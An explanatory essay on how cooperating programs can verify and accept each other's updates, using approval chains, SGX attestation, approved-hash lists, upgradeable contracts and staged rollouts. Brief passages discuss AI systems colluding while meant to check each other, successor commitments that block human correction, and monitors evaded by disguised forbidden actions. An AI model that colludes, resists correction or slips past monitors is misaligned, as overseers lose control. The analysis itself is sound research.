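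This theorem assumes that an agent's results depend only on what it does, not on its source code. This assumption fails when the agent faces a CliqueBot, because the agent can gain by rewriting its code to match the CliqueBot's.

The second theorem covers the more realistic case of an agent that chooses one response at a time, which can get stuck on a worse choice. Suppose the agent must press a button twice, with no memory of the first press, and the game pays $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If the agent thinks its other press is more than 2/3 likely to be red, it will press red. Two versions of a program could get stuck on an old cooperation method in the same way. Demski and colleagues have to assume that this doesn't happen, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They describe their results as mathematical sketches that are far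 from practical advice.

They also have a third theorem, which assumes less about coordination. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned working note, says this theorem requires an agent that knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. The note argues that if one of the theorem's assumptions is off by a small amount, the agent can expect to gain at most that amount by modifying itself.

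### A counterpart that follows the chain

In the two-player version, a user examines version 1 of the other side's program, including its test for approving successors. The user's program then cooperates with any version connected to version 1 by an unbroken chain of approvals.

```
version = version 1, which the user has examined
for next in the published chain:
    if version does not accept next:
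        defect
    version = next
if version == counterpart's code:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

In place of "say yes to chocolate", each version could promise to cooperate with the user's program as long as that program cooperates. This is safer than promising to cooperate whatever happens, which would let the user defect and get 4. If the promise holds, both sides get 3 through any number of approved updates. An update outside the chain gives both sides 1.

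Under rule 5, version 2 may accept programs that version 1 would refuse, so the user needs the code of every version between version 1 and the newest. Under rule 6, version 1 would have accepted everything that later versions accept, so the user can test the newest version directly against version 1 and ignore the rest.

Real programs have no oracle, and no test they can run is perfect. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any test that always finishes and must decide whether one program improves on another. The proof constructs an update that runs the test on itself, then behaves badly if the test accepts it and well if the test refuses it. Every such test therefore accepts some bad updates or refuses some good ones. Letting the test make random choices doesn't help, even if it only has to be right two-thirds of the time.

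A developer can choose which kind of mistake to allow. A program that searches for rule 5 proofs only up to a fixed length will wrongly refuse some updates, and each wrong refusal loses both sides 2 points per game. Tests that only sample a program's behaviour can wrongly accept some updates.

### What one faulty link costs

In a chain, a mistake about version 3 affects the decision about version 4, because version 3 determines which version 4 is acceptable. A faulty version 3 can approve anything, and the user's program will cooperate with whatever it approves. In version-tolerant matching, a mistake about version 3 doesn't affect the decision about version 4.

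The user gets 0 instead of 1 in every game against a defecting version. Over 200 games, the user loses 200 points, or 2,200 if S = −10. A single user who sees the result of each game would stop after the first one. These totals apply when many users each play the program once and don't share their results.

Small error rates also add up. Suppose each approval has a 1% chance of being wrong and, in the worst case, every version from the first wrongly approved one onward defects. The table gives the user's average payoff per game by the number of updates since the user last examined a version. Refusing to cooperate gives a payoff of 1. These figures are new calculations.

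| Updates | Chance that every link is sound | Payoff, S = 0 | Payoff, S = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.71 | 1.76 |
| 16 | 85% | 2.55 | 1.07 |
| 50 | 61% | 1.82 | −2.13 |
| 109 | 33% | 1.00 | −5.65 |

With the standard payoffs, the user can follow the chain for 109 updates before refusing becomes the better choice. With S = −10, the limit is 16.

A reader of Payor's post suggested making each approval more reliable than the last, so that the total risk stays small however long the chain gets. If the chance of error starts at 1% and halves with each update, there is at least a 98% chance that no approval is ever wrong. But the test for the tenth update could then be wrong only about once in 50,000 times. It is probably less work for the user to examine the current version afresh from time to time and start a new chain from there. If the chance of error stays at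 1% per update, doing this every ten updates keeps the risk of a faulty link in each chain below 10%.

Fresh examinations also guard against gradual drift. Moser and colleagues show that if a test runs each program for a limited time, every update in a chain can raise the test score while making the program worse by the standard that matters. For example, each version might cooperate in one more tested situation but in ten fewer untested ones.

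Judging a version only by its current behaviour is also a mistake. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al.) examines AI coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier systems of this kind favoured the versions with the best scores on programming benchmarks, but these scores were a poor guide to a version's potential to produce further improvements. In the chocolate model, a program can likewise output "yes" to chocolate and still accept a successor that outputs "no".

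### Are trusting a successor and trusting a stranger the same problem?

*Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a 2017 companion post to the chocolate model, argues that judging an opponent and judging a proposed successor both require a program to predict another program that may be as complex as itself. A program could therefore use the same code for both. If that is right, any good theory of cooperation is also a theory of safe updates, and neither problem can be much easier than the other.

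The rules partly support this. Refusing every successor is like always defecting, and accepting only identical code is like CliqueBot. But copying FairBot's reasoning in the most obvious way produced rule 4, which accepts every loser. So a method that works for cooperation may need substantial changes before it works for successors.

One commenter objected that a program always knows what its own successor is for, whereas a stranger can send false source code. Another added that the program can build its successor in a test environment and examine every part. This difference is real, but it concerns only whether the code is genuine. Knowing that the code is genuine doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle, since rule 3 rejects even an exact copy of itself.

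A developer also has no reason to fool their own test, whereas a stranger can get 4 instead of 3 by fooling it. Errors in a successor are therefore more likely to be accidents, unless the developer searches automatically through huge numbers of candidates. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a rich enough search is bound to find some candidates that work against whoever is searching.

For updates, the user faces both problems at once. Version 1 evaluates version 2 as its own successor, but to the user, version 2 is a stranger's code. The developer can inspect the real version 2, while the user sees only what the developer publishes. A chain of approvals therefore saves the user from judging each version but doesn't prove that the approved version is the one running.

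In the same discussion, the post's author proposed that two AI systems could get around this by designing a joint successor and building it in a place both can monitor. They would then gradually transfer their resources to it and shut down. Neither would have to trust code the other sends, because both would watch the construction. A commenter replied that the last step is vulnerable to cheating, since the systems are supposed to shut down at the same moment and one might not. The author answered that an AI could devise a very secure process, but didn't describe one.

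### When a commitment blocks a correction

A clause that binds later versions can also preserve the first version's mistakes. Suppose the clause requires each version to cooperate with every program the previous version cooperated with, and the developer then finds a bug that makes version 1 cooperate with certain defectors. Fixing the bug would violate the clause, so version 1 rejects the fix.

The developer may even prefer to keep the bug. Suppose 60% of the program's games are against users who enforce the clause, and 5% are against defectors who exploit the bug. With the standard payoffs, the bug loses the developer 0.05 points per game on average. Leaving the chain to fix it would lose 1.2, because 60% of games would drop from 3 points to 1. Even with S = −10, the bug loses only 0.55. At that payoff, the fix becomes worthwhile only if more than about 11% of games are against defectors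 who exploit the bug.

If a commitment to cooperate covers only programs that cooperate in return, later versions can still defect against programs that defect. Developers should therefore commit in writing only to the result that counterparts rely on, not to everything the old version did.

A bug in the acceptance test is harder to fix. Suppose version 1 follows rule 6 but wrongly refuses any program longer than a million characters. A version without this limit would accept programs that version 1 refuses, so version 1 would refuse that version too, and the limit would be permanent.

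The same conflict arises in AI safety research, where a system that lets people correct it is called corrigible. Demski and colleagues describe corrigibility as trust in the other direction, in which the AI system is content to let people modify it. A successor commitment conflicts with corrigibility if it stops people from installing a version they think is necessary. Such a commitment could also protect collusion between two AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work.

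Much of the conflict disappears if the clause controls only who recognises the new version and leaves the developer free to install it. The developer can then release an urgent correction at any time, but the correction is outside the chain, and users refuse to cooperate until they have examined it. If the examination takes 20 games, each side loses 40 points. A hostile developer gains nothing by leaving the chain, because the users defect and the developer gets 1 point instead of 4. This protection works only if users find out about the change before they next play.

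## Enforcing commitments with signing keys, hardware and approved lists

Users can refuse an unexamined version only if they know it has replaced the old one. When the counterpart runs on another company's computer, they need to know which version is running and who can replace it. Computer security offers several ways to find out.

The systems described here protect data and online services. Applying them to program games is an analogy, and the payoffs below are new calculations. Other researchers have made the same connection. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists trusted hardware and smart contracts among the devices that could let AI systems make binding commitments. *Conditional Recall* (2025) considers how trusted hardware could make it credible that an AI agent has forgotten something.

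| What identifies the program | Updates that keep the same identity | Who could let a hostile update through |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of its exact code | None | A reviewer who approves a bad version |
| Developer's signature | Anything the developer signs | The developer, or a thief with the signing key |
| Public list of approved hashes | Any version that enough signers approve | Enough signers acting together, or a thief with their keys |
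| Fixed specification | Any code that provably meets it | Whoever left a gap in the specification |
| Address of a replaceable smart contract | Anything its administrator installs | The administrator, or anyone who gains the same powers |
| Signed commitment of an AI agent | Any change within the commitment | The operator, or a thief with the operator's key |

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. Schemes that rely on attestation also fail if someone breaks the hardware or steals its signing key.

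### How a processor attests to a program

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) run a program inside an enclave, an area of memory that the rest of the computer can't read or alter. Anati, Gueron and colleagues (2013), in *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing*, describe how an enclave proves to someone elsewhere what it is running:

1. The other party sends a challenge containing a fresh number.
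2. The enclave creates a new pair of keys and writes a message containing the public key and its response to the challenge.
3. The processor produces a report that contains the enclave's identity and a hash of this message.
4. A separate enclave, reserved for this job, checks the report and signs it with a key that no other software can use.
5. The other party checks the signature, the identity and the response.

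The fresh number stops anyone from reusing an old report. The public key ties later messages to the enclave that produced the report. So as long as version 2 can't access the private key, a developer can't show version 1 and then let version 2 answer.

The report contains two identities. MRENCLAVE is a hash of the enclave's code and starting data, their position in memory and their security settings. MRSIGNER is a hash of the public key of whoever signed the program, usually its developer. The developer also gives each program a product number and a security version number.

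Attestation covers the program but not all of its inputs. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) warns that users may strategically misreport inputs to their own agents. An operator could run an approved FairBot and give it the wrong source code for its counterpart.

### Trusting a hash or trusting a developer

A rule that accepts only one MRENCLAVE value works much like CliqueBot and is just as brittle. It can be stricter, since compiling the same source code with a different compiler may change the hash. But a user can approve the hash of a program that differs from their own, which CliqueBot doesn't allow. Someone first has to read that program's source code and confirm that it produces the hash.

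The choice of identity also determines whether an updated program can still read its stored secrets. SGX provides a "seal key" for encrypting data that must survive a shutdown, and the program specifies which identity the key depends on. If the key depends on MRENCLAVE, only exactly the same code can obtain it, so any update loses access. If it depends on MRSIGNER, later versions from the same developer can also obtain it, provided they have the same product number and an equal or higher security version number. Intel's simplified sealing function uses the developer's identity by default (*Introduction to Intel SGX Sealing*, Intel, 2016).

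This default could catch out a counterpart. Anati and colleagues expect many services to use attestation rarely, perhaps only at enrolment, and to rely afterwards on a communication key that they gave the enclave. Suppose a program seals such a key and uses it to identify itself in every game. There are two possible results when its developer releases an update:

- If the key depends on MRENCLAVE, the new version can't identify itself. The counterpart defects until it has approved the new hash, and each side gets 1.
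- If the key depends on MRSIGNER, the new version inherits it, and the counterpart doesn't notice the update. If the new version defects, its side gets 4 and the counterpart gets 0.

A user who checks the hash once and trusts the key afterwards therefore trusts every later version that the developer signs. The developer can then deviate without being detected, which rules out cooperation in any pure equilibrium of the one-shot game. Cooperation would have to depend on something outside that game, such as the developer's reputation or a legal contract. Checking the hash before every game avoids this problem, but then every update needs approval.

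### What a version floor prevents

Suppose version 1 has a bug that lets attackers take control of it. Version 2 fixes the bug, and the developer raises the security version number from 1 to 2. When version 2 seals a new secret, such as a key, it can restrict access to software with a security version number of at least 2. Version 2 can still read everything version 1 stored, but version 1 can't read the new secret. So nobody can reinstall version 1 and use version 2's new key to pass it off as version 2.

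The floor protects only new secrets, because version 1 can still read the secrets it sealed. If the program keeps its old identification key after the update, an attacker can still use that key through version 1. The developer therefore needs to replace the key and tell counterparts to stop accepting the old one.

A floor also gives no protection against the developer, who sets the number. A hostile version 3 with the right signature and a security version number of 3 passes the check. If the developer fixes a bug but forgets to raise the number, the flawed version keeps its access. Two versions with the same number could also treat a counterpart differently, since Anati and colleagues explain that versions with different functions can share a security version number. They add that it's up to the developer to tell customers which versions are equally secure.

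A program could avoid depending on the developer's signature by choosing which new version gets its key. SGX lets two enclaves on the same machine check each other's identity, so version 1 could tie the key to its own hash and give it only to a version 2 that passes a successor test of the kind discussed earlier. Someone who stole the developer's signing key would then also need to find a flaw in version 1's test to get the program's key. Anati and colleagues don't propose this, but their mechanisms allow it.

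### Keys that only approved versions receive

Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025) point out in *Dstack* that existing trusted hardware platforms have no robust way to stop a developer from replacing a harmless version with a malicious one. To limit the developer's power, their system, dstack, uses a separate key service to issue keys instead of the individual processor. The service releases an application's keys only to machines whose attested code hash is on an approved list. A smart contract, a program on a public blockchain, holds the list.

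An upgrade that needs several signatures takes seven steps:

1. The developers publish the new version and submit its hash to the application's contract.
2. The contract asks for signatures from chosen people, who might include developers, security auditors and community representatives.
3. The blockchain records each signature publicly.
4. Once enough people have signed, the contract adds the hash to its list.
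5. A second contract, which governs the whole key service, updates its own records.
6. The key service starts giving the application's keys to machines that run the new version.
7. Those machines start the new version, which can read the application's existing data.

A counterpart could accept any program that can use the application's key, since only approved versions should receive that key. This would give two companies the kind of shared list recommended earlier, which neither can change alone. Each company would hold one signing key, and the contract would require both signatures to approve an update. Either company could then block an update, but the old versions would keep cooperating while the companies disagreed.

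The signers have to know what they are approving. A hash identifies the finished program but doesn't prove that it came from the source code they read. Zhou and colleagues recommend builds that anyone can repeat to get an identical file. Where this is impractical, dstack can build the program inside an attested machine from a named copy of the source. Neither method detects malicious code that the reviewers missed.

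An attacker could also target the key service. In the simpler design, every computer in the service holds a complete copy of the root key, from which the service derives all other keys. An attacker who compromises one computer can then impersonate any approved program. A second design splits the root key so that an attacker has to compromise a set number of computers.

Zhou and colleagues treat developers and administrators as possible attackers, but their security analysis assumes that dstack's own components work correctly and does not cover direct attacks on the hardware. Researchers have found several such attacks, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt. Zhou and colleagues say such a compromise may be hard to detect.

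### How one service approves its updates

Lit Protocol uses dstack for a hosted service called Chipotle and publishes its release procedure. Two of four signers have to approve a new version's hash, and installing that version is a separate step. The key service does not release keys to a version installed without approval, and an approved version has no effect until someone installs it.

Before approving a release, each signer is supposed to do three things:

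- confirm that an automated system built the program from reviewed source code
- recalculate the hash
- review the changes since the last approved release.

Requiring two of the four signatures makes theft harder. If a thief has an independent 5% chance of getting each key, the chance of getting at least two is 1.4%. But Lit controls the signers, so one break-in could expose several keys, and the requirement offers little protection if Lit itself is dishonest. An approved hash also takes effect as soon as the signers execute the change, so users have no time to object.

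Besides Lit's signers, a separate group at Phala, the company behind dstack, approves the operating systems and key services. Any two of its three signers can give that approval. The operating system measures the application, so a hostile operating system could report an approved hash while running a different application. If each of Phala's keys has the same 5% chance of being stolen, there is a 2.1% chance that a thief gets two keys from at least one of the groups.

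Going back to an earlier version is easier than releasing a new one because old hashes stay on the approved list until two signers remove them. Anyone able to install software could bring back a version with a known bug without a new approval. SGX's version floor would at least stop that version from reading newer secrets.

Customers can also host Chipotle themselves and choose their own signers. This protects them from a bad release by Lit, but it lets them approve any version, including a hostile one. A counterpart should check who owns the list of approved versions as well as what is on it.

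### Fixing the specification instead of the code

With an approved list, people have to examine every release. *Trust and Verify* (Birgersson, Artho and Balliu, 2025) describes TRUVALT, a system that avoids this by fixing what the program must do and letting the code change. TRUVALT runs in an SGX enclave, and the attested hash covers a main program, a specification and Dafny, a tool that tries to prove automatically that code meets its specification. TRUVALT treats the working code as data, so replacing that code doesn't change the hash.

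To release an update, the developer sends new code to the enclave. If Dafny proves that the code meets the specification, the enclave translates it into Python and stores it in encrypted form. If the proof fails, the old version stays in use. Users check the hash and the specification once and don't need to inspect later versions.

In one test, the researchers replaced one sorting method with another, and Dafny accepted the change. In another, they changed a single comparison in a vote-counting function from "more than half" to "at least half", and Dafny rejected it.

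Running five small functions inside the enclave took about 50% longer than running them outside. Checking an update took an average of 168 seconds inside the enclave and about 2 seconds outside. Of 771 test files that should have passed, 747 did. The other 24 would count as wrong refusals, which do little harm because the old version keeps running and cooperating.

The same idea could produce a more tolerant CliqueBot. Two sides could run identical attested frameworks whose specification requires cooperation with any program that presents the same hash. Either side could then refactor its code or fix bugs without asking the other. Changing the specification would change the hash and end cooperation.

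The design assumes that the developer may be hostile, so everything depends on the specification. Some of Birgersson and colleagues' example specifications have large gaps. Their vote counter must return either −1, for an error, or the number of votes for a value that more than half the sensors reported. A function that always returned −1 would pass. Their taxi counter must return either 0 or a number above 100, so a function that always returned 500 would pass too. In a program game, a specification that only required the program to return "cooperate" or "defect" would accept DefectBot.

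A hostile developer could also exploit a bug in Dafny or in the step that combines the code with the specification. The CloneBots lost to a trick of this kind. Birgersson and colleagues assume that another component has already removed illegal characters and statements from submitted code.

The system can't stop someone who controls the host computer from restoring an older version. But that version also met the specification, so the specification's guarantees still hold.

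### Smart contracts that can change

Once a developer puts a smart contract on a blockchain, nobody can edit its code. Developers get around this by using two contracts. Users send requests to a proxy, which holds the data and forwards each request to a second contract containing the code that handles it. To upgrade, the developer publishes a new version of the second contract and stores the new version's address in the proxy.

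A CliqueBot that compared two proxies would find them identical even after one side had installed a hostile update, because the update doesn't change the proxy's own code. An acceptance rule therefore has to follow the address stored in the proxy and check the code at that address before every game.

*Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson, 2024) examined 44 million contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, using data up to mid-2023. It classified 3% of them, about 1.3 million, as upgradeable proxies. Developers had upgraded only 4,397 of these. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues, 2025) identified proxies by their behaviour and found that they made up 14.2% of about 51 million contracts. It estimated that 32.2% of these proxies, or 4.6% of all the contracts, allow upgrades.

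So most upgradeable contracts have never changed, and a counterpart can learn little from their history about how their administrators would use the power to change them. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) says that this power often belongs to whoever deployed the contract.

Liu and colleagues also found that well-meant upgrades can break other programs' requests. Of 583 upgraded proxies, 276 had changes that could do this, and the researchers traced failures in 584 transactions to such changes.

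They describe one case in which an attacker took over the upgrade process itself. In April 2024, attackers used a bug to steal about $300,000 from Pike Finance, which ran a system for moving funds between blockchains. The team released an upgrade to fix the bug, but the new code changed how the contract arranged its stored data, so the contract could no longer find the record showing that its set-up was complete. Another attacker exploited this to install a malicious version, gained administrator privileges and stole $1.6 million.

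In this account, the attacker didn't need to steal a signing key, because the faulty fix gave outsiders a way to install new code. Anyone judging a replaceable contract therefore has to examine the code that controls upgrades as well as the people authorized to make them.

### AI agents that keep their identity while they change

When an AI model learns, its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) change, so a hash of the old weights no longer matches. Several proposals from 2026 therefore tie an agent's identity to something more stable.

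In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose a written commitment for each robot that keeps learning after deployment. The commitment covers the robot's purpose, its forbidden actions, the limits of its authority and who may update it. The robot's identity is a hash of this commitment. It can learn new skills within the limits without changing its identity. Widening the limits or switching to a different model supplier requires the operator's signature and produces a new hash on a public record.

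A separate monitor enforces the commitment by checking what each proposed action would read, change or spend. Qin and colleagues tested several monitors against 32 attempts to disguise a forbidden action. A monitor that checked only the action's name let through 75% of the attempts, while one that traced the action's effects let through none. They tested only a restricted set of actions and note that no method can work out the effects of every program.

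They also tried to identify models from their behaviour. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which come from different companies, gave identical answers to all 24 test questions. A counterpart relying on that test wouldn't notice if an operator swapped one for the other.

The main difficulty for program games is that the commitment limits an agent to certain actions but leaves it free to choose among them. For example, an agent that may either pay into a joint project or keep the money could learn to keep it every time without changing its identity. To prevent this, the commitment would have to require cooperation explicitly, and the monitor would have to recognise a defection.

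The operator's key can authorise any change to the commitment, so a dishonest operator, or anyone who steals the key, could approve a hostile update. Qin and colleagues add that operators who have to sign too often may stop paying attention to what they sign. They disclose that they built some of the systems they cite as evidence. They know of no test that has taken one agent through the whole process.

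*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) defines a language agent's identity as a signed series of commitments to its prompts and memory. The series continues even if the underlying model is replaced. Anyone who stole the signing key could continue the series with hostile instructions. The paper also distinguishes unauthorised changes to a model from authorised changes based on poisoned data, which would carry a valid signature.

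Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, treat an agent as its identity record, memory and code, and allow its model and host computer to change. When the agent moves, the old copy stops working before the new one takes over, and participating services reject any further requests from the old copy. In one supervised study, an agent completed five round trips between two AI systems, Codex and Muse, each on the first attempt.

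Zhao and Zhao don't claim that the agent behaves the same way after such a move. A counterpart should therefore treat a new model as an update, even when the agent's name, memory and code are unchanged.

Their method also assumes that the people in charge of the agent are honest. If someone makes a malicious copy of the agent with working passwords, outside services may keep accepting it until they cancel those passwords.

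## Moving from one version to the next in stages

When one person controls an agent, they can stop the old copy just before starting the new one. A program with many independent users can't switch all at once, because some users will update weeks before others. In the meantime, old and new versions will play each other, and the results will determine whether anyone wants to update first.

### Why strict programs can't loosen gradually

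Suppose everyone runs the same CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and its developers write a more tolerant replacement. The replacement's code is different, so every old copy defects against it, and the first user to install it loses everyone else's cooperation.

The new version should cooperate only with programs that will cooperate in return, which means defecting against old CliqueBots until their users switch. Both sides then get 1 when old meets new. If the new version cooperated with old copies, they would still defect, so they would get 4 and it would get 0. An old copy surrounded by such programs would get 4 in every game, and its user would have little reason to update.

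Let x be the share of a user's counterparts that have switched. With the standard payoffs, the user's average is

- after switching: 3x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 2x
- without switching: 3(1 − x) + 1x = 3 − 2x

Switching pays only if x is above 1/2. If the new version also brings a benefit b in each game, perhaps because it is cheaper to run, the tipping point falls to

1/2 − b/(2(R − P)),

which is 40% for b = 0.4. These formulas and the table below are new calculations. The table leaves out any benefit.

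| Share that has switched | Payoff on the new version | Payoff on the old version | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 | 2.9 | 2.81 |
| 40% | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.04 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 55% | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.01 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.64 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.81 |

A group could switch first and get the others to follow, but its members would do worse until that happened. With b = 0.4, members of a group of just over 40% would get about 2.2 per game during that time, down from 3 before. Once the others had switched, the group's members would get 3.4 per game, so two later games would make up the loss from each early one.

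Slow rollouts lose many points even when one organisation runs every copy. In the tournament of ten CliqueBots described earlier, updating five at a time loses 100 points in total. If the organisation updates one program after each tournament, it plays nine tournaments with mixed versions and loses 660 of the 2,430 points available in them.

FairBots don't have this problem because their old and new versions cooperate with each other, as long as the proofs still fit their search budgets. Developers of strict programs need another way to move from one version to the next.

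### Switching on an agreed date

The simplest way is for everyone to switch at once:

1. The developers publish the exact text of the new version, and the users examine it.
2. Everyone agrees on the game at which the new version takes over.
3. Each user prepares the new program without putting it into service.
4. At the agreed game, everyone switches.
5. Anyone who missed the switch installs the new version as soon as possible.

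| Stage | Old meets old | Old meets new | New meets new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | Both cooperate | Doesn't happen | Doesn't happen |
| Just after it, if some users are late | Both cooperate | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| Once everyone has switched | Doesn't happen | Doesn't happen | Both cooperate |

It is safer to set the switch for a game number than for a time of day. If two sides play once a minute and switch by clocks that differ by five minutes, they run different versions for five games and each loses 10 points.

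Nobody can exploit a user who updates late, because mismatched programs both defect. The bigger danger is that users doubt that others will switch. A user who expects more than half of their counterparts to switch should switch too, but one who expects the plan to fail should keep the old version, and if enough users expect it to fail, it will.

### Counting who is ready

The payment network Bitcoin deals with this doubt by counting how many participants are ready before a change takes effect. Its miners add blocks of transactions to a shared record, and other computers, called nodes, check each block against the rules. Wuille, Todd and colleagues (2015), in *BIP 9*, specified a procedure for changing those rules:

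1. Developers release software that contains the change, and signalling opens about a month later.
2. Miners who are ready set a particular bit in the blocks they produce.
3. The software counts these signals over each period of 2,016 blocks, which takes about two weeks.
4. If at least 1,916 blocks (95%) carry the signal, the change locks in, and everyone has one more period to prepare.
5. The new rules take effect.

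If the signals don't reach the threshold within a year, the proposal fails and the old rules continue. If software detects a change it doesn't recognise, it warns its user once that change has locked in.

The Taproot upgrade used a lower threshold and a longer wait. In *BIP341*, ajtowns (2021) gave the threshold as 1,815 of 2,016 blocks (90%). Signalling was open from 24 April to 11 August 2021, and Taproot could not activate before block 709,632, which he expected in mid-November. It activated at that block, according to Bitcoin Optech, which publishes technical news about Bitcoin.

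Both thresholds are far above the tipping point for CliqueBots, which seems sensible given the payoff table. At 55% adoption, switching is already the better choice, but users who have switched average only 2.1 because so many of their games are against the old version. At 95%, they average 2.9.

BIP 9 is for backward-compatible changes, meaning that old software still accepts blocks made under the new rules, whereas an old CliqueBot rejects any new version. Bitcoin is therefore evidence that a large group without a leader can count its members' readiness and act on the result, but not that strict programs would survive a partial switch.

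A signal is also an unverified claim. Bitcoin Core's *version bits miners faq* (2016) describes signaling as a way for miners to show that they can validate the new rules, but counting signals can't confirm that they do. In July 2015, shortly after an earlier upgrade reached its 95% threshold, a small miner produced an invalid block. Roughly half of the network's mining power turned out to be working without fully checking blocks, and the network split for six blocks. Users of a program game should therefore ask for attestation of the installed version, if available, instead of relying on a promise to install it.

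High thresholds also give a minority a veto. At 95%, miners who produce slightly more than 5% of the blocks can stop a change that everyone else wants. *BIP 343*, an alternative plan for activating Taproot, required miners to signal in the final period before the deadline, when nodes could reject blocks without the signal. It argued that miners could otherwise block a widely supported change indefinitely.

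In 2026, a similar requirement went badly for the people who adopted it. *BIP 110* (Ohm, 2025) proposed limiting non-payment data in transactions for a year. The threshold was only 55%, and the proposal couldn't fail in the way a BIP 9 proposal can. From block 961,632 onwards, nodes that had adopted it would reject every block that lacked the signal, even if support was below the threshold.

The network split on 8 August 2026. The next day, Atack (2026), in *BIP 110*, asked other developers to agree to mark the proposal as closed. Murch, another contributor, reported that just under 2.5% of recent blocks had carried the signal. The breakaway chain had gained two blocks while the main chain gained 134, and its only miner had since announced they were stopping. One supporter objected that an estimated 18,000 nodes were enforcing the new rules, but those nodes still needed miners to produce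 blocks.

In the CliqueBot model, a user who switches when 2.5% of the others have switched gets an average payoff of 1.05, compared with 2.95 for staying. Setting a date doesn't change those payoffs, so a plan to switch on an agreed date should include a way to call it off if too few people are ready.

### Writing the clause into the first release

Developers who plan ahead can avoid the tipping point altogether. They write version 1 so that it accepts any later version that passes a successor test, and then proceed as follows:

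1. Before releasing version 1, they include the successor test and a rule for retiring the version.
2. They publish version 2, along with whatever proof or signatures the test requires.
3. Users run the test on version 2 before anyone puts it into service, and report any refusals.
4. The developers announce a retirement date for version 1, and users install version 2 whenever it suits them.
5. On that date, version 1 stops cooperating and version 2 stops accepting it.

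| Stage | Version 1 meets version 1 | Version 1 meets version 2 | Version 2 meets version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Both cooperate | Doesn't happen | Doesn't happen |
| Overlap | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| After retirement | Both defect | Both defect | Both cooperate |

The first person to update still gets 3 from everybody, plus any benefit from the new version, and nobody has to guess what the others will do.

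Both version 1 and version 2 must contain the retirement rule. Otherwise, version 2 would stop cooperating with leftover copies of version 1 on the chosen date, while those copies kept cooperating with it. Each user still on version 1 would get 0 and each user on version 2 would get 4, making a harmless update hostile. A version 1 that first checks whether its counterpart will cooperate, as a FairBot does, avoids this problem without needing a retirement date.

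This method can't rescue CliqueBots already in service, because their code has no clause. It also relies on the successor test being sound.

### Accepting the new version before anyone runs it

Developers can also separate the decision to accept a version from the decision to install it. This requires a list of approved versions that both sides share and that isn't part of the code they compare:

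```
if my code is on the shared list and counterpart's code is on it:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

CliqueBots don't read such a list, so their users need one agreed switch to a "bridge" version that does. After that, updates can go out gradually:

1. On an agreed date, everyone replaces CliqueBot with the bridge version.
2. Reviewers examine version 2 and add it to the list while nobody is running it.
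3. Everyone waits until all the programs can read the new edition of the list.
4. Users install version 2 at their own pace.
5. The reviewers remove the bridge version from the list.

| Stage | Bridge meets bridge | Bridge meets version 2 | Version 2 meets version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 is on the list but not in service | Both cooperate | Doesn't happen | Doesn't happen |
| Users are installing version 2 | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
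| The bridge version is off the list | Both defect | Both defect | Both cooperate |

The program checks its own code as well as its counterpart's so that removing a version stops cooperation on both sides. If it checked only its counterpart's code, a leftover bridge version would keep cooperating with version 2 and get 0.

The wait in step 3 keeps a bridge version from using a saved copy of the old list, which would cause the same problem as separate lists that disagree. The two programs can also prevent this by agreeing before each game on which numbered edition of the list to use.

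Phala, the company behind the key service dstack, uses much the same order for updates that need several people's approval. An operator first prepares the update, which produces a hash of the new version and a one-time token. The owners then approve the hash on a blockchain. When the operator commits the update, Phala checks that the owners approved the hash and that the new version still matches it, then restarts the program. The old version runs until the restart, so an operator who abandons the update before then has nothing to undo.

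This is evidence that approving a version before installing it is practical. But Phala's procedure updates one customer's own program, and no rival has to agree to the update.

### What a hostile update can gain during the overlap

Gradual updates give a hostile version time to do damage. Suppose two sides have n rounds left to play, and a hostile update defects for w rounds before the user shuts it out. During those rounds it gets T, and afterwards both sides defect and get P. If the developer had kept cooperating, they would have got R in every round. The attack doesn't pay if

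wT + (n − w)P ≤ nR, which means w ≤ n(R − P)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs, w can be at most two-thirds of n, or 20 rounds out of 30. The attacker must therefore spend at least a third of the remaining rounds shut out, which equals the minimum catch rate for a single game. This limit and the figures below also come from new calculations.

| Rounds of defection, out of 30 | Attacker's total | User's total, S = 0 | User's total, S = −10 |
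|---|---|---|---|
| 0, both defect throughout | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 45 | 25 | −25 |
| 10 | 60 | 20 | −80 |
| 20 | 90 | 10 | −190 |
| 25 | 105 | 5 | −245 |

Cooperating for all 30 rounds would give each side 90 points. An attacker who defects for 20 rounds also gets 90, so they gain nothing by attacking. But the user gets only 10, which is 20 fewer than if they had defected throughout. With S = −10, that shortfall grows to 220 points. An overlap short enough to deter a self-interested developer can therefore still be far too long for a user who meets a careless or malicious one.

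If nobody checks the results during the overlap, w is the length of the whole overlap. Checking after every round reduces w to about 1.

The limit also depends on how many rounds remain. A user who needs 10 rounds to shut out a bad version is safe from self-interested attacks only if at least 15 rounds remain. With 12 left, the attacker would get 42 points by defecting for 10 rounds but only 36 by cooperating. If both sides know which round will be the last, they should stop accepting new versions some time before it.

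### Delays before a change takes effect

A timelock is a compulsory wait between approving a change and carrying it out. Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* recommends one for important systems that use its key service, along with approval by several people:

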